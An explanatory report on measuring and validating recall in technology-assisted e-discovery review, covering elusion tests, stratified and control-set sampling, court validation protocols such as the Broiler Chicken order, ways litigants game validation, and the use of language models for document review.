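*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an average reviewer reads 300 documents a day. At that rate, one person would need about a year to read a discard pile of 100,000 documents, but only a week to read a random sample of 1,500. The sample can put limits on how many relevant documents the pile holds, provided the assessor judges the sampled documents correctly and without knowing what the search did with them. How much the sample shows about recall also depends on how many relevant documents the search found.

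### One elusion rate, two levels of recall

Suppose an assessor reads 1,500 random documents from the pile of 100,000 and finds 3 relevant ones. Elusion in the sample is 0.2%. Scaling up gives an estimate of the number missed, and from that an estimate of recall:

missed = size of pile × (relevant in sample ÷ size of sample) = 100,000 × 3 ÷ 1,500 = 200

recall = found ÷ (found + missed)

Because the sample contained only three relevant documents, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 41 to 583 missed documents. If 583 had been missed, only 2.5% of samples would contain three or fewer relevant documents. If 41 had been missed, only 2.5% would contain three or more. The simpler plus-or-minus formula in many textbooks is unreliable with so few relevant documents, and here it would give a range from slightly below zero to 430.

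The table applies the same sample to two searches, one that found 4,000 relevant documents and one that found 200.

| Documents missed | Recall if the search found 4,000 | Recall if it found 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (the estimate) | 95% | 50% |
| 583 (upper limit) | 87% | 26% |
| 41 (lower limit) | 99% | 83% |

The first search is nearly complete. The second has probably missed about half of what exists and may have missed three quarters.

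In 2013 a federal judge in a lawsuit over Biomet hip implants seems to have repeated the kCura team's mistake of judging a search by its elusion rate alone. According to The Future Society/IEEE, the judge learned that 0.55% to 1.33% of the documents excluded by keywords were relevant, and concluded that further review would find "a comparatively modest number". Those percentages amounted to 85,800 to 207,480 documents, out of an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 relevant ones in the whole collection. At the midpoints of these two ranges, the keywords had excluded about 39% of the relevant documents.

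Review software can encourage the same error when it sets the sample size from a confidence level and margin of error that the user enters. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, 95% confidence and a 5% margin produce a sample of 383 from a pile of 100,000 documents. The margin applies to elusion, so in that pile it amounts to 5,000 documents. If the sample contains 5 relevant documents, the pile holds between about 400 and 3,000 at 95% confidence. Recall is then at least 91% for a review that found 30,000 relevant documents, but could be as low as 57% for one that found 4,000.

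ACEDS recommends working backwards from the lowest acceptable recall. A search that found 4,000 documents and needs 75% recall can miss at most 1,333, or 1.33% of the pile, because 4,000 is 75% of 5,333. A sample of 1,078 with no more than 7 relevant documents would show that elusion is below this limit. The search that found only 200 can miss only 67, or 0.067% of the pile, and a much larger sample is needed to show that elusion is that low.

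The estimate also depends on the size of the pile. If the 1,500 documents had come from a pile of one million, the same three relevant ones would suggest that the search missed about 2,000. Since it found 4,000, its estimated recall would be 67% instead of 95%.

### When the sample contains no misses

If a sample contains no relevant documents, the estimate is that the search missed none and had 100% recall, however few documents it found. This estimate is useless without an upper limit on elusion. The rule of three gives an approximate 95% confidence limit of 3 divided by the sample size.

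The rule comes from the chance that a sample of n documents contains no relevant ones. If a share p of the pile is relevant, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) gives the examples of 150 documents to show that elusion is at most 2%, and 300 to show that it is at most 1%.

If a sample of 1,500 from the pile of 100,000 contains no relevant documents, elusion is at most 0.2%, so the search missed at most 200 relevant documents. Recall is then at least 95% for the search that found 4,000 and at least 50% for the search that found 200. The rule puts the whole 5% risk on one side. A two-sided interval, like the one from 41 to 583, would raise the upper limit on elusion to about 3.7 divided by the sample size. That allows for 246 missed documents, and the second search could then have a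 recall of 45%.

To show at least 75% recall, the first search would need a sample of only 225 documents with no misses, but the second would need 4,500. The second search would probably fail this test even if its true recall were 90%. It would then have missed 22 documents, and a sample of 4,500 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With a larger sample that allows a few misses, a good search is less likely to fail, but reviewers must read more documents.

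The rule applies to any kind of document, so it also shows what a sample is likely to miss. The Future Society/IEEE suggest sampling 6,000 documents to check what keywords excluded, and note that such a sample will almost always include at least one example of any kind of document that makes up 0.05% of the pile. It can easily miss rarer kinds. If the pile of 100,000 holds a single report of a dangerous side effect, a sample of 1,500 has a 1.5% chance of containing it.

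### Sampling the whole collection

An assessor can also estimate recall directly from a random sample of the whole collection. The assessor marks the relevant documents in the sample and calculates what share of them the search found. This method does not assume that the search's results are correct, because the assessor judges both the documents the search found and those it discarded.

Only the relevant documents in the sample count towards the estimate. For 95% confidence, the number needed is:

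relevant documents needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ margin²

The required number is largest when recall is 50%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula then gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385. If recall is 80%, about 246 are enough, but nobody knows the recall in advance.

Ahmadia and colleagues point out that 385 is the number of relevant documents a sample needs, though people in e-discovery often take it to be the size of the whole sample. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 385 documents would contain about four relevant ones. To find 385, an assessor would have to read about 38,500 documents, which would take about 128 days at 300 a day.

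Ahmadia and colleagues give an easier case, a collection of one million documents of which 25% are relevant. A sample of 1,600 contains 400 relevant documents. The review had found 350 of these, so estimated recall is 87.5%, give or take about 3 points. If only 1% of the collection were relevant, a sample of the same size would contain about 16 relevant documents. If the review had found 14 of them, the estimate would again be 87.5%, but the interval would run from 62% to 98%.

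The method can become impractical when few documents are relevant. For the search that found 200 documents, the collection contains an estimated 400 relevant ones, so finding 385 of them would mean reading nearly everything. A correction for small populations reduces the reading to about half the collection, which is still far more than most people would read to check a search.

### A control set chosen before the search

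A control set is a direct recall sample drawn and judged before the search begins. The judgments stay hidden from the software and the people who adjust it. When the search is finished, the estimate of recall is the share of relevant control documents that it found. Stopping rules such as QBCB use hidden samples on the same principle.

Judging the set early lets the team estimate prevalence while it can still change its plans. The team can also test a language model's instructions on the set before paying to run them on the whole collection.

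This advantage disappears if the team keeps adjusting the search to do better on the control set. Suppose the set contains 50 relevant documents and the team tries ten different instructions, each with a true recall of 80%. Their scores will vary by chance, and if their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. The team will choose that one and report 88%, though it is no better than the others. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing a fresh random sample whenever the control set has been used to adjust the search. They also quote advice that whoever writes the instructions should not be the person who judged the control documents.

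A control set can also go out of date. In a lawsuit, new documents may arrive after the team has drawn the set, and the lawyers' idea of what is relevant may change as they learn about the case. Recall estimated from the old judgments then describes an outdated collection or an outdated definition of relevance.

A control set needs as many judgments as any other direct sample. An elusion test can use fewer, but much of the saving comes from accepting a wider interval. ACEDS compares the two for a collection of 150,000 documents, in which a review found 4,000 of the 4,500 relevant ones. Measuring recall to within 5 points would take a control set of about 5,000 documents. The elusion sample has only 1,078, but with 3 relevant documents in it, recall could be anywhere between 83% and 99%. Matching the control set's margin would take an elusion sample of about 3,000.

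The saving is smaller still when the discard pile is nearly the whole collection. An elusion sample then needs to be roughly the direct sample's size multiplied by recall, so at 80% recall it saves about a fifth of the work. At 1% prevalence, a margin of error of 5 points could require up to 23,000 judgments. The saving also assumes that the reviewers' earlier decisions were correct.

### Documents that reviewers judged wrongly

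The calculations for the two searches in the worked case counted every found document as relevant, 4,000 in one search and 200 in the other. In a technology-assisted review, such calculations also assume that reviewers rejected nothing relevant, because an elusion test usually samples only documents that nobody read. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the help page for one widely used review program, says of the program's test, "It does not second-guess human decisions", and advises users to check their reviewers' consistency separately.

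Allowing for both kinds of mistake changes the formula:

recall = correctly found ÷ (correctly found + wrongly rejected + never read)

Each term counts only relevant documents. To estimate them, an assessor samples separately from the documents that reviewers accepted, those they rejected and those nobody read. Statisticians call this a stratified sample, and each group is a stratum. Another ACEDS article gives a hypothetical example with five million documents:

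| | Accepted | Rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Each sampled document stands for | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column of the sample. It treats all 250,000 accepted documents as correct and adds 80,000 missed ones, which gives a recall of 76%. The stratified estimate of recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

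Nearly all of the difference comes from the rejected documents. Correcting only the errors among the accepted ones would lower recall from 76% to 74%. The review in this example is very poor, because 40% of the rejected documents are relevant, but even a low error rate matters when reviewers have rejected far more documents than they accepted.

The weights in the fourth row are needed because the assessor read one in 500 of the accepted documents but only one in 2,000 of those nobody had read. Adding up the relevant documents in the three samples without weighting them would give 450 out of 690, or 65%.

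The margin of error has to combine the uncertainty from all three samples. If F is the estimated number of relevant documents found, M the number missed, and Var the variance (the square of the standard error) of each estimate, then:

margin = 1.96 × √(M² × Var(F) + F² × Var(M)) ÷ (F + M)²

Here the margin is about 2.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of 3,000 from the whole collection would have had a margin of about 5 points, so dividing the sample roughly halved the uncertainty for the same amount of reading. The elusion test's interval runs from 70% to 81%, far from the stratified estimate. That interval reflects only chance variation in which unread documents were sampled.

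Ahmadia and colleagues describe another way to calculate recall, which does not rely on the reviewers' acceptances. They estimate the total number of relevant documents from prevalence and subtract the estimated number missed to get the number found. In their example, a collection of 500,000 documents has a prevalence of 2%, or 10,000 relevant documents. They estimate from a sample of the discard pile that the review missed about 3,300, so recall is 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%. That interval treats the 10,000 as exact, but it is also an estimate. If it came from a sample of 1,500, the total could be from about 6,800 to 14,200, so recall is more uncertain than the interval shows.

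An elusion test and a sample of everything can also give different results in real reviews. In Redgrave's opioid comparison, the older process had 64% recall by the expert's judgments, but it had scored 100% on its own elusion test because the sample contained no relevant documents. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* (2026) that when a contract reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the process dropped it and also used the mistake to train the software.

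The elusion test was probably close to right about the documents nobody had read, since recall was 97% when the contract lawyers' decisions were excluded. The 64% figure is based on only 73 relevant documents, so its interval runs from roughly 52% to 75%.

### How many documents the guidelines ask for

The Future Society/IEEE use a simpler design with two groups, the documents a review accepted and all others, read or unread. They recommend sampling 400 documents from the first group and a number from the second that rises as relevant documents become rarer. The table compares some of these sample sizes with a direct sample. The last column gives the median margin of error for recall across all possible results of the two samples, excluding those with estimated recall below 60%.

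| Prevalence | Direct sample, 5-point margin at worst | Recommended sample of everything not accepted | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | Up to 3,850 | 2,230 | 4.2 points |
| 5–7% | 5,500–7,700 | 3,400 | 4.9 points |
| 2–3% | 12,800–19,300 | 7,260 | 5.8 points |
| 1–2% | 19,300–38,500 | 9,570 | 6.9 points |
| Below 1% | More than 38,500 | 12,050 | 10.0 points |

The recommended samples grow more slowly than the direct ones mainly because the guidelines allow a wider margin when prevalence is low. The medians weight all possible results equally, although some are much more likely than others, so they are only a rough guide to what a particular review will get. The guidelines suggest a sample of 3,400 when nobody has even a rough idea of prevalence.

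Dividing the collection more finely doesn't solve the problem of rare relevant documents, because each one found in the sample of unread documents can still represent thousands of others.

### Elusion tests in an Irish lawsuit

The Irish lawsuit in which Harbison and colleagues tested a commercial review tool also allows a direct comparison of elusion tests with blind stratified ones. The case concerned the failure of a large insurance company, with about $1 billion at stake. O'Halloran and colleagues used 169,000 documents from three former administrators of the company. Ten barristers, working in pairs, searched these for material relevant to ten broad requests, once with the commercial tool and once with Grossman and Cormack's rival tool. They were supposed to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents in three consecutive batches of 200 were relevant, but some reviews ended early because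 the case settled.

For the blind test, the researchers divided the documents into 11 groups by which tool had presented them and how the barristers had marked them. An independent reviewer, who did not see the earlier decisions, judged up to 1,600 documents from the group that neither tool had presented and up to 400 from each of the other groups. For the elusion test, the original barristers judged a sample of what the commercial tool had left unread, and an independent reviewer then judged the same sample. The table gives the commercial tool's recall on the six requests that had all three tests.

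| Request | Blind stratified test | Elusion test, original barristers | Elusion test, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The barristers' elusion tests gave a recall 16 to 36 points higher than the blind test on five requests, and a lower one on request 4. In the blind test, the commercial tool had a lower recall than its rival on all six requests, but the elusion tests would have made it look better than its rival on requests 1, 3 and 7.

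The wide gaps between the two readings of the same sample may come from very few documents. O'Halloran and colleagues give 2,395 documents as a typical size for such a sample. At that size, the barristers' 91% on request 9 would mean one or two relevant documents in the sample, and the independent reviewer's 40% about two dozen, so a few judgments on borderline documents could decide whether the review looked nearly complete or poor.

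The settlement prevented the blind test, but Request 10 provides a check that does not depend on it. The request covered everything about the administrators' management of the company, and the documents came from the administrators' own files. The commercial tool's review found about 8,100 relevant documents, and the elusion test put its recall at 89%, which implies about 9,100 in total. Barristers using the rival tool had marked about 23,500 documents relevant before the settlement stopped them. If those marks were right, the commercial tool's recall was at most 34%. Some of the marks may have been too generous, but more than half would have to be wrong for 89% to be possible.

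These comparisons are convincing evidence that the elusion tests were unreliable, but weaker evidence of how far they overstated recall. Grossman and Cormack also co-wrote this paper. It describes its blind estimate using counts from the samples but doesn't state how it weighted groups of different sizes, and it gives no confidence intervals for its recall figures. The blind results in the table average 52%, but Harbison and colleagues report an average of 57% for the same reviews, so the two papers must disagree on at least one request.

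O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to stop using elusion tests altogether, which goes further than their evidence requires. A blind elusion sample of adequate size can still show how many relevant documents nobody read, and it is much cheaper than any other way of ruling out a very large number. It cannot establish the recall of a review in which people also rejected documents by hand, and lawyers should not present it as if it could.

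### Estimates without intervals

A recall estimate of 80% can mean that a search found 308 of the 385 relevant documents in a sample, with an interval of 76% to 84%, or 8 of 10, with an interval of 44% to 97%. In the second case, the search may have missed more than half of the relevant documents. A person who receives only "80%" cannot tell which case it was, so they should not accept the figure without its interval and the counts used to calculate it.

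The interval can also show that a search may have met its target despite a low estimate. In the worked case, the search that found 200 documents had an estimated recall of 50%, against a target of 75%. Its interval of 26% to 83% includes the target, so the sample was too small to show whether the search had failed. A wide interval is not a problem if it lies entirely above or below the target, as with the range of 83% to 99% in the ACEDS example. The person relying on the search should compare the lower end of the interval with the recall they need, and ask whether the sample covered every group in which relevant documents could have been lost.

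The table compares the designs at a prevalence of 1%, with 95% confidence.

| Design | What it estimates | Judgments needed at 1% prevalence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion sample | Relevant documents left in the discard pile; recall only if earlier judgments were correct | Up to about 23,000 for a 5-point margin | Leaves out relevant documents that reviewers read and rejected |
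| Elusion sample with no misses | An upper limit on elusion | About 1,000 to rule out recall below 75% | A good search often fails, because one relevant document in the sample is enough |
| Direct recall sample | Recall and prevalence for the whole collection | Up to 38,500 for a 5-point margin | An affordable sample contains too few relevant documents |
| Control set | The same, using judgments made before the search | Up to 38,500 for a 5-point margin | Overstates recall once people use it to improve the search |
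| Stratified sample | Recall, including the effect of reviewers' mistakes | About 10,000 for a margin of around 7 points, using two groups | A few wrong judgments in the largest group, or missing weights, distort the result |

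## How courts and parties validate a search, and how validation is gamed

In a lawsuit, the party that searched for the documents usually also draws the validation sample, judges it and calculates recall. That party may want some documents to stay in the discard pile, and its opponent can't repeat the test because it has no access to the pile. Courts and practitioners have therefore written validation protocols, which set in advance how a party must test its search and what it must show the other side.

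### The Broiler Chicken order

In January 2018, a federal court in Illinois issued a protocol of this kind in an antitrust suit over chicken prices, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Maura Grossman signed the order as the court's special master, an outside expert who supervises part of a case. She also co-wrote much of the research on technology-assisted review (TAR) described so far.

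The test begins when the producing party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents. The party divides the collection into groups and draws a random sample from each:

| Group | Sample if the party used TAR | Sample if people read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the review accepted as relevant | 500 | 500 |
| Documents a person read and rejected | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents that TAR left unread | 2,000 | None |

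The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of where each came from or how anyone marked it. A lawyer who knows the case then judges them all. This lawyer may have worked on the original review, so the assessment is blind but not necessarily independent.

Recall under the order is a stratified estimate, with each sample scaled up to the size of its group. The order does not require a confidence interval.

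The producing party must give its opponent the recall estimate, the figures behind it and a table with the expert's judgment of every sampled document. It must also hand over any relevant, non-privileged documents in the sample that it had not already produced. The opponent can then calculate a confidence interval for recall and read examples of what the review missed.

Those examples matter because recall alone does not decide the outcome. The order treats an estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but a review below that range can still pass, and one that reaches it can fail. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or marginal and repetitive. Two reviews could both have 75% recall, but if one missed hundreds of copies of a newsletter and the other missed the only emails in which executives discussed prices, the second would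 be much harder to defend as complete. If the parties disagree, the special master decides.

A party whose review is incomplete must continue it and may have to validate it again. Repeated tests give a poor search more chances to pass by luck. The order does not correct for this, but the opponent receives the results of each test and so knows how many there were.

### The 2023 model protocol

The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) is a template that parties can adapt to their case. It draws on the Broiler Chicken order and adds a test of what the keywords excluded.

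In the chicken case, the parties negotiated keywords without having to sample the excluded documents. The producing party proposed terms, the requesting party suggested changes, and each side could later make one more request for additional terms. The requesting party could also propose a few people whose email should go to TAR without a keyword filter. The validation test covered only the documents that remained after filtering, and the order assumed that this collection was already adequate.

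Under the model protocol, reviewers judge an unlabeled mix of 400 documents that the keywords kept and 6,000 that the keywords excluded. The numerical test supports using the keywords if the excluded documents contain at most a tenth as many relevant ones as the kept documents. This means the keywords' recall must be at least 91% (100 out of 110).

A separate test of the review uses 400 accepted documents and 3,400 of the others. An estimated recall of 75% or more counts as evidence that the review was reasonably complete. A search that barely passed both tests would have an overall recall of about 68%.

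Both tests also require reviewers to check whether any missed document in the sample is important and unique, meaning that it could help decide the case and contains information not found in the documents kept. One such document is enough to require a change to the keywords, or to suggest that the review needs more work.

| | Broiler Chicken order | Model protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Test of keyword exclusions | None | 6,400 documents |
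| Test of the review | 3,000 documents | 3,800 documents |
| Who judges | A lawyer who knows the case, blind | Blind reviewers, with no stated qualifications |
| Guide to adequate recall | 70–80%, not decisive | 75% or more, with a check of what the review missed |
| What the opponent receives | Every judgment, the recall estimate and missed relevant documents | Counts for each group and the relevant documents in the samples |

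The model protocol applies its 75% threshold to recall estimated from samples, so a search can pass by luck. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 relevant ones, and a review accepts 10,000 documents, of which 7,000 are relevant. Its recall is 70%, but with the standard samples it would have about a one in four chance of scoring 75% or more. The companion guidelines recommend a larger sample when relevant documents are this rare.

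Its disclosure rules are also weaker in that they require a party to share test results only if it believes the results show that the search was effective. A party could fail a test, improve the search, test again and disclose only the passing result.

### What courts have required

Neither protocol's recall figure is a general legal standard, and courts have been reluctant to set one. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in 2024 a federal court hearing sexual assault claims by Uber passengers required disclosure of recall and prevalence but declined to specify a percentage for either. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) reports that parties often treat an estimated recall of at least 70% as adequate. Some agree on a minimum of 75%.

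Courts usually let the producing party choose how to search. In *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), women who had applied to the fire department objected to the city's use of TAR. The court agreed that the city was "best situated to decide" how to search its own email. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), a housing discrimination suit, the plaintiffs complained that the city had trained its software badly. The court rejected the complaint only after examining the process privately, and it ordered the city to give more details of the training.

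A party that can choose its search method may still have to prove that the method worked. In 2021, a special master weighed competing validation plans in an antitrust case over diisocyanates, chemicals used to make polyurethane. The Future Society and IEEE cite the case as recognising the producing party's freedom to choose its method while requiring a reasonable process. They also report that the court ordered an end-to-end estimate of recall, so that relevant documents lost at the keyword stage would count as missed.

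Courts can therefore compel validation, but a requesting party can't be sure that its judge will, or how demanding the test will be. Another 2024 order, in litigation over social media and teenagers, told each party to take reasonable steps to validate its review but did not specify those steps. Ahmadia and colleagues complain that federal courts have addressed what counts as successful e-discovery too rarely, and in terms too specific, to give litigants a standard.

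### Cost, proportionality and the human baseline

Requesting parties want measured recall because they cannot read the documents the search rejected, and a large production may contain few useful ones. Guha and colleagues describe a suit in which families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting sued the gun-maker Remington and complained that it had produced more than 18,000 random cartoons, along with thousands of pictures of people go-karting and socialising.

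Producing parties object that validation gives opponents another way to run up costs. Guha and colleagues report complaints from defence lawyers that plaintiffs use demands for transparency to discourage new methods and extract confidential information. The Future Society and IEEE describe parties who adopt TAR to save money, then have to defend positions that nobody would have questioned in a manual review, such as their right to withhold irrelevant documents from opponents.

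How much a test costs depends on the case. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which handling 322,524 electronic documents cost $791,700 in total, or about $2.45 each. At that rate, the Broiler Chicken sample would cost about $7,400, though an expert's time may cost more. At 300 documents a day, one reviewer would need 10 days for that sample and 34 days for both tests in the model protocol. The tests would add little to the cost of reviewing a million documents, but in a small case they could cost more than the search itself. The order lets a party ask for smaller samples if the standard sizes would be disproportionate.

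Producing parties can also point out that reading everything by hand would often fail the same test. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) collects studies in which human reviewers averaged recall of 50% to 59%. It would be unfair to reject a machine search with 70% recall in favour of people who find less. This is a good reason not to demand near-perfect recall from software, but recall should still be measured. The Broiler Chicken order applies its test to manual review as well, which avoids the double standard.

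### Review by language models

*Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024), by Grossman, Cormack and Jason Baron, argued that a language model should pass two checks before lawyers rely on it. Studies should first show that a specific tool and procedure work on a range of requests and collections. Each review that uses them should then pass the same kind of blind, sampled test as any other review.

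When they wrote the article, they knew of no study showing that language models did better than the best existing TAR. In one experiment, TREC's assessors had already judged almost all the documents relevant, so it did not test whether a model could find rare documents. Another reported higher recall than human reviewers but did not compare the model with established TAR. They also warned that small changes to a prompt could greatly change the results, and that models may have seen old test collections during training. The mixed results of Redgrave's opioid comparison, which Cormack and Grossman analysed in 2026, support some of this caution, but they come from only one lawsuit.

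Ahmadia and colleagues take a more favourable view in their 2026 article, treating a language model that classifies documents one by one as TAR "with a new classification engine". They advise lawyers to defend its use through validation and documentation, and to explain the process without disclosing more than necessary. Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells review software, while Grossman and Cormack developed a competing method. Despite these opposing interests, both groups think lawyers should test the finished review by sampling.

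The existing rules can cover language models. The federal requirement of a reasonable inquiry applies whichever tool a lawyer uses, and the duty in the social media order to validate a "review process" is broad enough to include a language model. Ahmadia and colleagues also list an April 2025 order in litigation over insulin prices that describes a validation protocol, so courts were still handling validation case by case as language models came into use.

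The Broiler Chicken samples would need some adjustment for a review in which an AI model reads and classifies every document. There might be no documents that a person had read and rejected, so the party would have to decide how to use that part of the sample. The model protocol's two groups would work unchanged, since they separate accepted documents from all the others, regardless of who or what judged them. The Broiler Chicken order also calls for a lawyer to judge the sample, so a party following it could not have the AI model check its own classifications.

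### Losses before the measured stage

Even an honestly run test is misleading if keywords have already removed many relevant documents. In the example below, the Broiler Chicken test would estimate recall at around 80%, the top of its guide range, although the company had found only 48% of the relevant documents.

| Stage | Relevant documents left | Recall of this stage | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
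| Company's files | 1,000 | | 100% |
| After the keyword filter | 600 | 60% | 60% |
| After the review | 480 | 80% | 48% |

If the keywords keep only 60% of the relevant documents, no improvement to the review can bring overall recall above 60%. To reach 75% overall with the review's recall still at 80%, the keywords would have to keep about 94%. The 60% figure is plausible, because Grossman and Cormack put the recall of the keywords in the Biomet case at about that level. The negotiated queries at TREC had much lower recall.

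Each added stage of a search loses more relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if keywords, TAR and human reviewers each had 70% recall, the whole process would find 34% of the relevant documents. At 85% each it would find 61%, and dropping the keywords would raise that to 72%. They recommend running TAR without a keyword filter where cost allows, or using very broad keywords.

According to *An Uncommon Task* (2022), Baron, who had worried about keywords since the tobacco litigation, later called the relevant documents they miss the "dark matter" of discovery. A search can miss such documents even when both sides agreed on the keywords in good faith and the recall figure is accurate for the documents it covers. The opponent should ask how many relevant documents existed before the first filter, as well as how many the review found after it.

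### A narrow definition of relevance

A party can also raise its recall by counting fewer documents as relevant. Suppose a request asks for everything about a company's pricing, and the search found 400 of the 1,000 such documents in the files, a recall of 40%. If the assessor counts only documents that mention a specific price agreement, there may be just 500 relevant documents, of which the search found 375. Recall rises to 75% even though the search results are the same.

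Narrow definitions of relevance tend to make a search look more complete because explicit documents are easier to find. In this example, the stricter standard removed only 25 of the 400 documents found but 475 of the 600 missed. Blind assessment doesn't prevent this, because applying the same narrow standard to every document has the same effect whether or not the assessor knows where each came from.

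Both protocols make this hard for the requesting party to notice. It receives relevant documents from the sample but not the ones the assessor judged irrelevant, which is where a narrow definition would show. Producing parties have good reason to withhold those, since they may contain trade secrets or private matters. A judge or special master could read some of them privately, much as the court privately reviewed the training process in *Winfield*. Guha and colleagues recommend more such review by judges who understand the technology.

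### Averages that hide a gap

A single recall figure can hide poor results for the documents that matter most. In an example from Guha and colleagues, a request has 1,000 relevant documents, made up of 800 technical reports and 200 emails. The search finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75%, but recall is 88% for the reports and only 25% for the emails, where people may have written more candidly.

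In *Epic v. Apple*, the plaintiffs complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple produced were versions of one automatically generated email. They argued that Apple could report more than 75% recall while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents. These figures are consistent, because finding all 2.2 million emails and 1.6 million of 2.8 million other relevant documents would give an overall recall of 76%. The dispute arose even though, under the parties' protocol, large sets of duplicate or automatic documents were not supposed to count towards recall.

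Guha and colleagues used research on attacks against machine learning to look for weaknesses throughout TAR. Some involve the training examples, or changes to documents that confuse the software. Others come from combining very different requests in one search, stopping too early or relying on weak measures of success. In a small simulation, they gave the software one relevant document as an example and hid another among 1,329 irrelevant emails. The software did not find the hidden document until about the 400th round of labelling, so stopping earlier would have missed it.

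Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but preventable. Many of the tactics require deliberate misconduct that courts can already punish, and opponents can question witnesses or demand details of the search. But the threat of punishment may be weaker than it sounds, because sanctions for incomplete discovery are rare. The researchers suggest this may be because no one can reliably measure whether parties comply. They do not want lawyers to return to manual review, which had its own errors and rarely came with any measure of quality.

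Their main remedy is better measurement, including separate recall figures for important types of document and a close look at what the search missed. But separate figures need much larger samples, because a sample large enough to measure recall for all 1,000 documents in the example might contain very few of the 200 relevant emails. Parties can probably run separate tests only for the few types most likely to matter.

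### A poor hunt for misses

In the 1996 article, Blair pointed out that a recall study can reward lazy evaluators, and wrote that a sloppy one could build a career on being "continually the bearer of good news". Suppose a search found 300 relevant documents. An evaluator who looks for relevant documents it missed and finds 50 will report a recall of 86%, while a more persistent evaluator who finds 900 will report 25% for the same search. The first result is better news for whoever paid for the study.

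Some evaluators stop early because they don't know where to look, but Blair also thought that many were trying to confirm that a system worked when they should have been trying to disprove it. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because a software company's own researcher who reports poor results may lose the company sales or even lose their job. Blair warned that this could bias a study even if the researcher meant to be objective.

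Court protocols reduce this problem by requiring random samples of a fixed size. Evaluators cannot keep recall high by running a few unimaginative queries, because they do not choose which documents they judge. They can still judge carelessly or strictly, so someone who benefits from high recall should not make the final decision on borderline documents.

### A protocol for a party that wants to withhold

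These safeguards depend heavily on the honesty of the producing party, which usually runs the test. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) introduces a procedure in which honesty is the producing party's best strategy. The procedure aims to give the plaintiff every relevant document and only as many irrelevant ones as are needed to prove that nothing is missing.

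The defendant gives all the documents to a trusted third party, such as a company that already stores its email or someone the court provides, and then tells the third party which documents are relevant. The third party has a numerical description of each document and assumes that a straight boundary separates the relevant documents from the irrelevant ones. It does not judge relevance itself. If each document has only one score, the boundary is a cutoff.

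Suppose ten documents have scores from 1 to 10, and the relevant ones are 8, 9 and 10. If the defendant reports them honestly, the procedure works as follows:

1. The third party looks for critical documents, meaning those reported as irrelevant that could be relevant even if every other label were correct. Here the only one is document 7, because the cutoff could lie just below it.
2. The third party sends documents 7 to 10 to the plaintiff, who agrees that 7 is irrelevant and the others are relevant.
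3. The cutoff must now lie between 7 and 8, so documents 1 to 6 are irrelevant and stay private.

If the defendant hides document 8 and reports only 9 and 10, document 8 becomes the critical one. The third party sends it to the plaintiff, who recognises it as relevant, and a court settles any dispute. The third party then has no confirmed irrelevant document to mark the cutoff, so it releases all ten. If the defendant hides document 9 instead, no cutoff can separate 8 and 10 from the rest, and the plaintiff again receives everything. Either lie would expose more of the defendant's files and still reveal the hidden document.

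Dong and colleagues prove that the same approach works for documents with many numerical features if a boundary of the assumed kind separates the two groups perfectly. For a large collection, the parties can apply it to a sample. The plaintiff then chooses a classifier that fits the agreed labels, and the third party uses it to select relevant documents from the whole collection. Completeness then depends on how well the classifier works on documents outside the sample.

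The assumption of a clean boundary is a serious obstacle in practice, because competent lawyers often disagree about relevance and documents that use unfamiliar words may not fall on the expected side of any simple boundary. Privacy can also disappear when the software uses too many features. If there are more features than documents, a straight boundary can usually separate any group of documents from the rest, which makes every irrelevant document critical and lets the plaintiff see them all.

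The protocol also relies on the defendant to give the third party a complete collection. Dong and colleagues argue that this duty is easier to enforce than a duty to produce only relevant documents, because a party told to hand over everything can't excuse a missing document by saying it thought the document was irrelevant. But if the defendant leaves an email account out of the collection, the protocol can't detect the omission.

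## How complete the searches of AI research assistants are

Nobody can sample all the web pages that an AI research assistant never reached, whereas a court can order a company to sample the documents its search rejected. To measure an assistant's recall, researchers therefore choose questions for which they already have a list of relevant items and count how many of those items it finds. The result depends partly on the list. If the list is the 50 papers cited in a survey article, an assistant that returns 40 equally good papers from outside it will score zero.

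### Papers that experts cited

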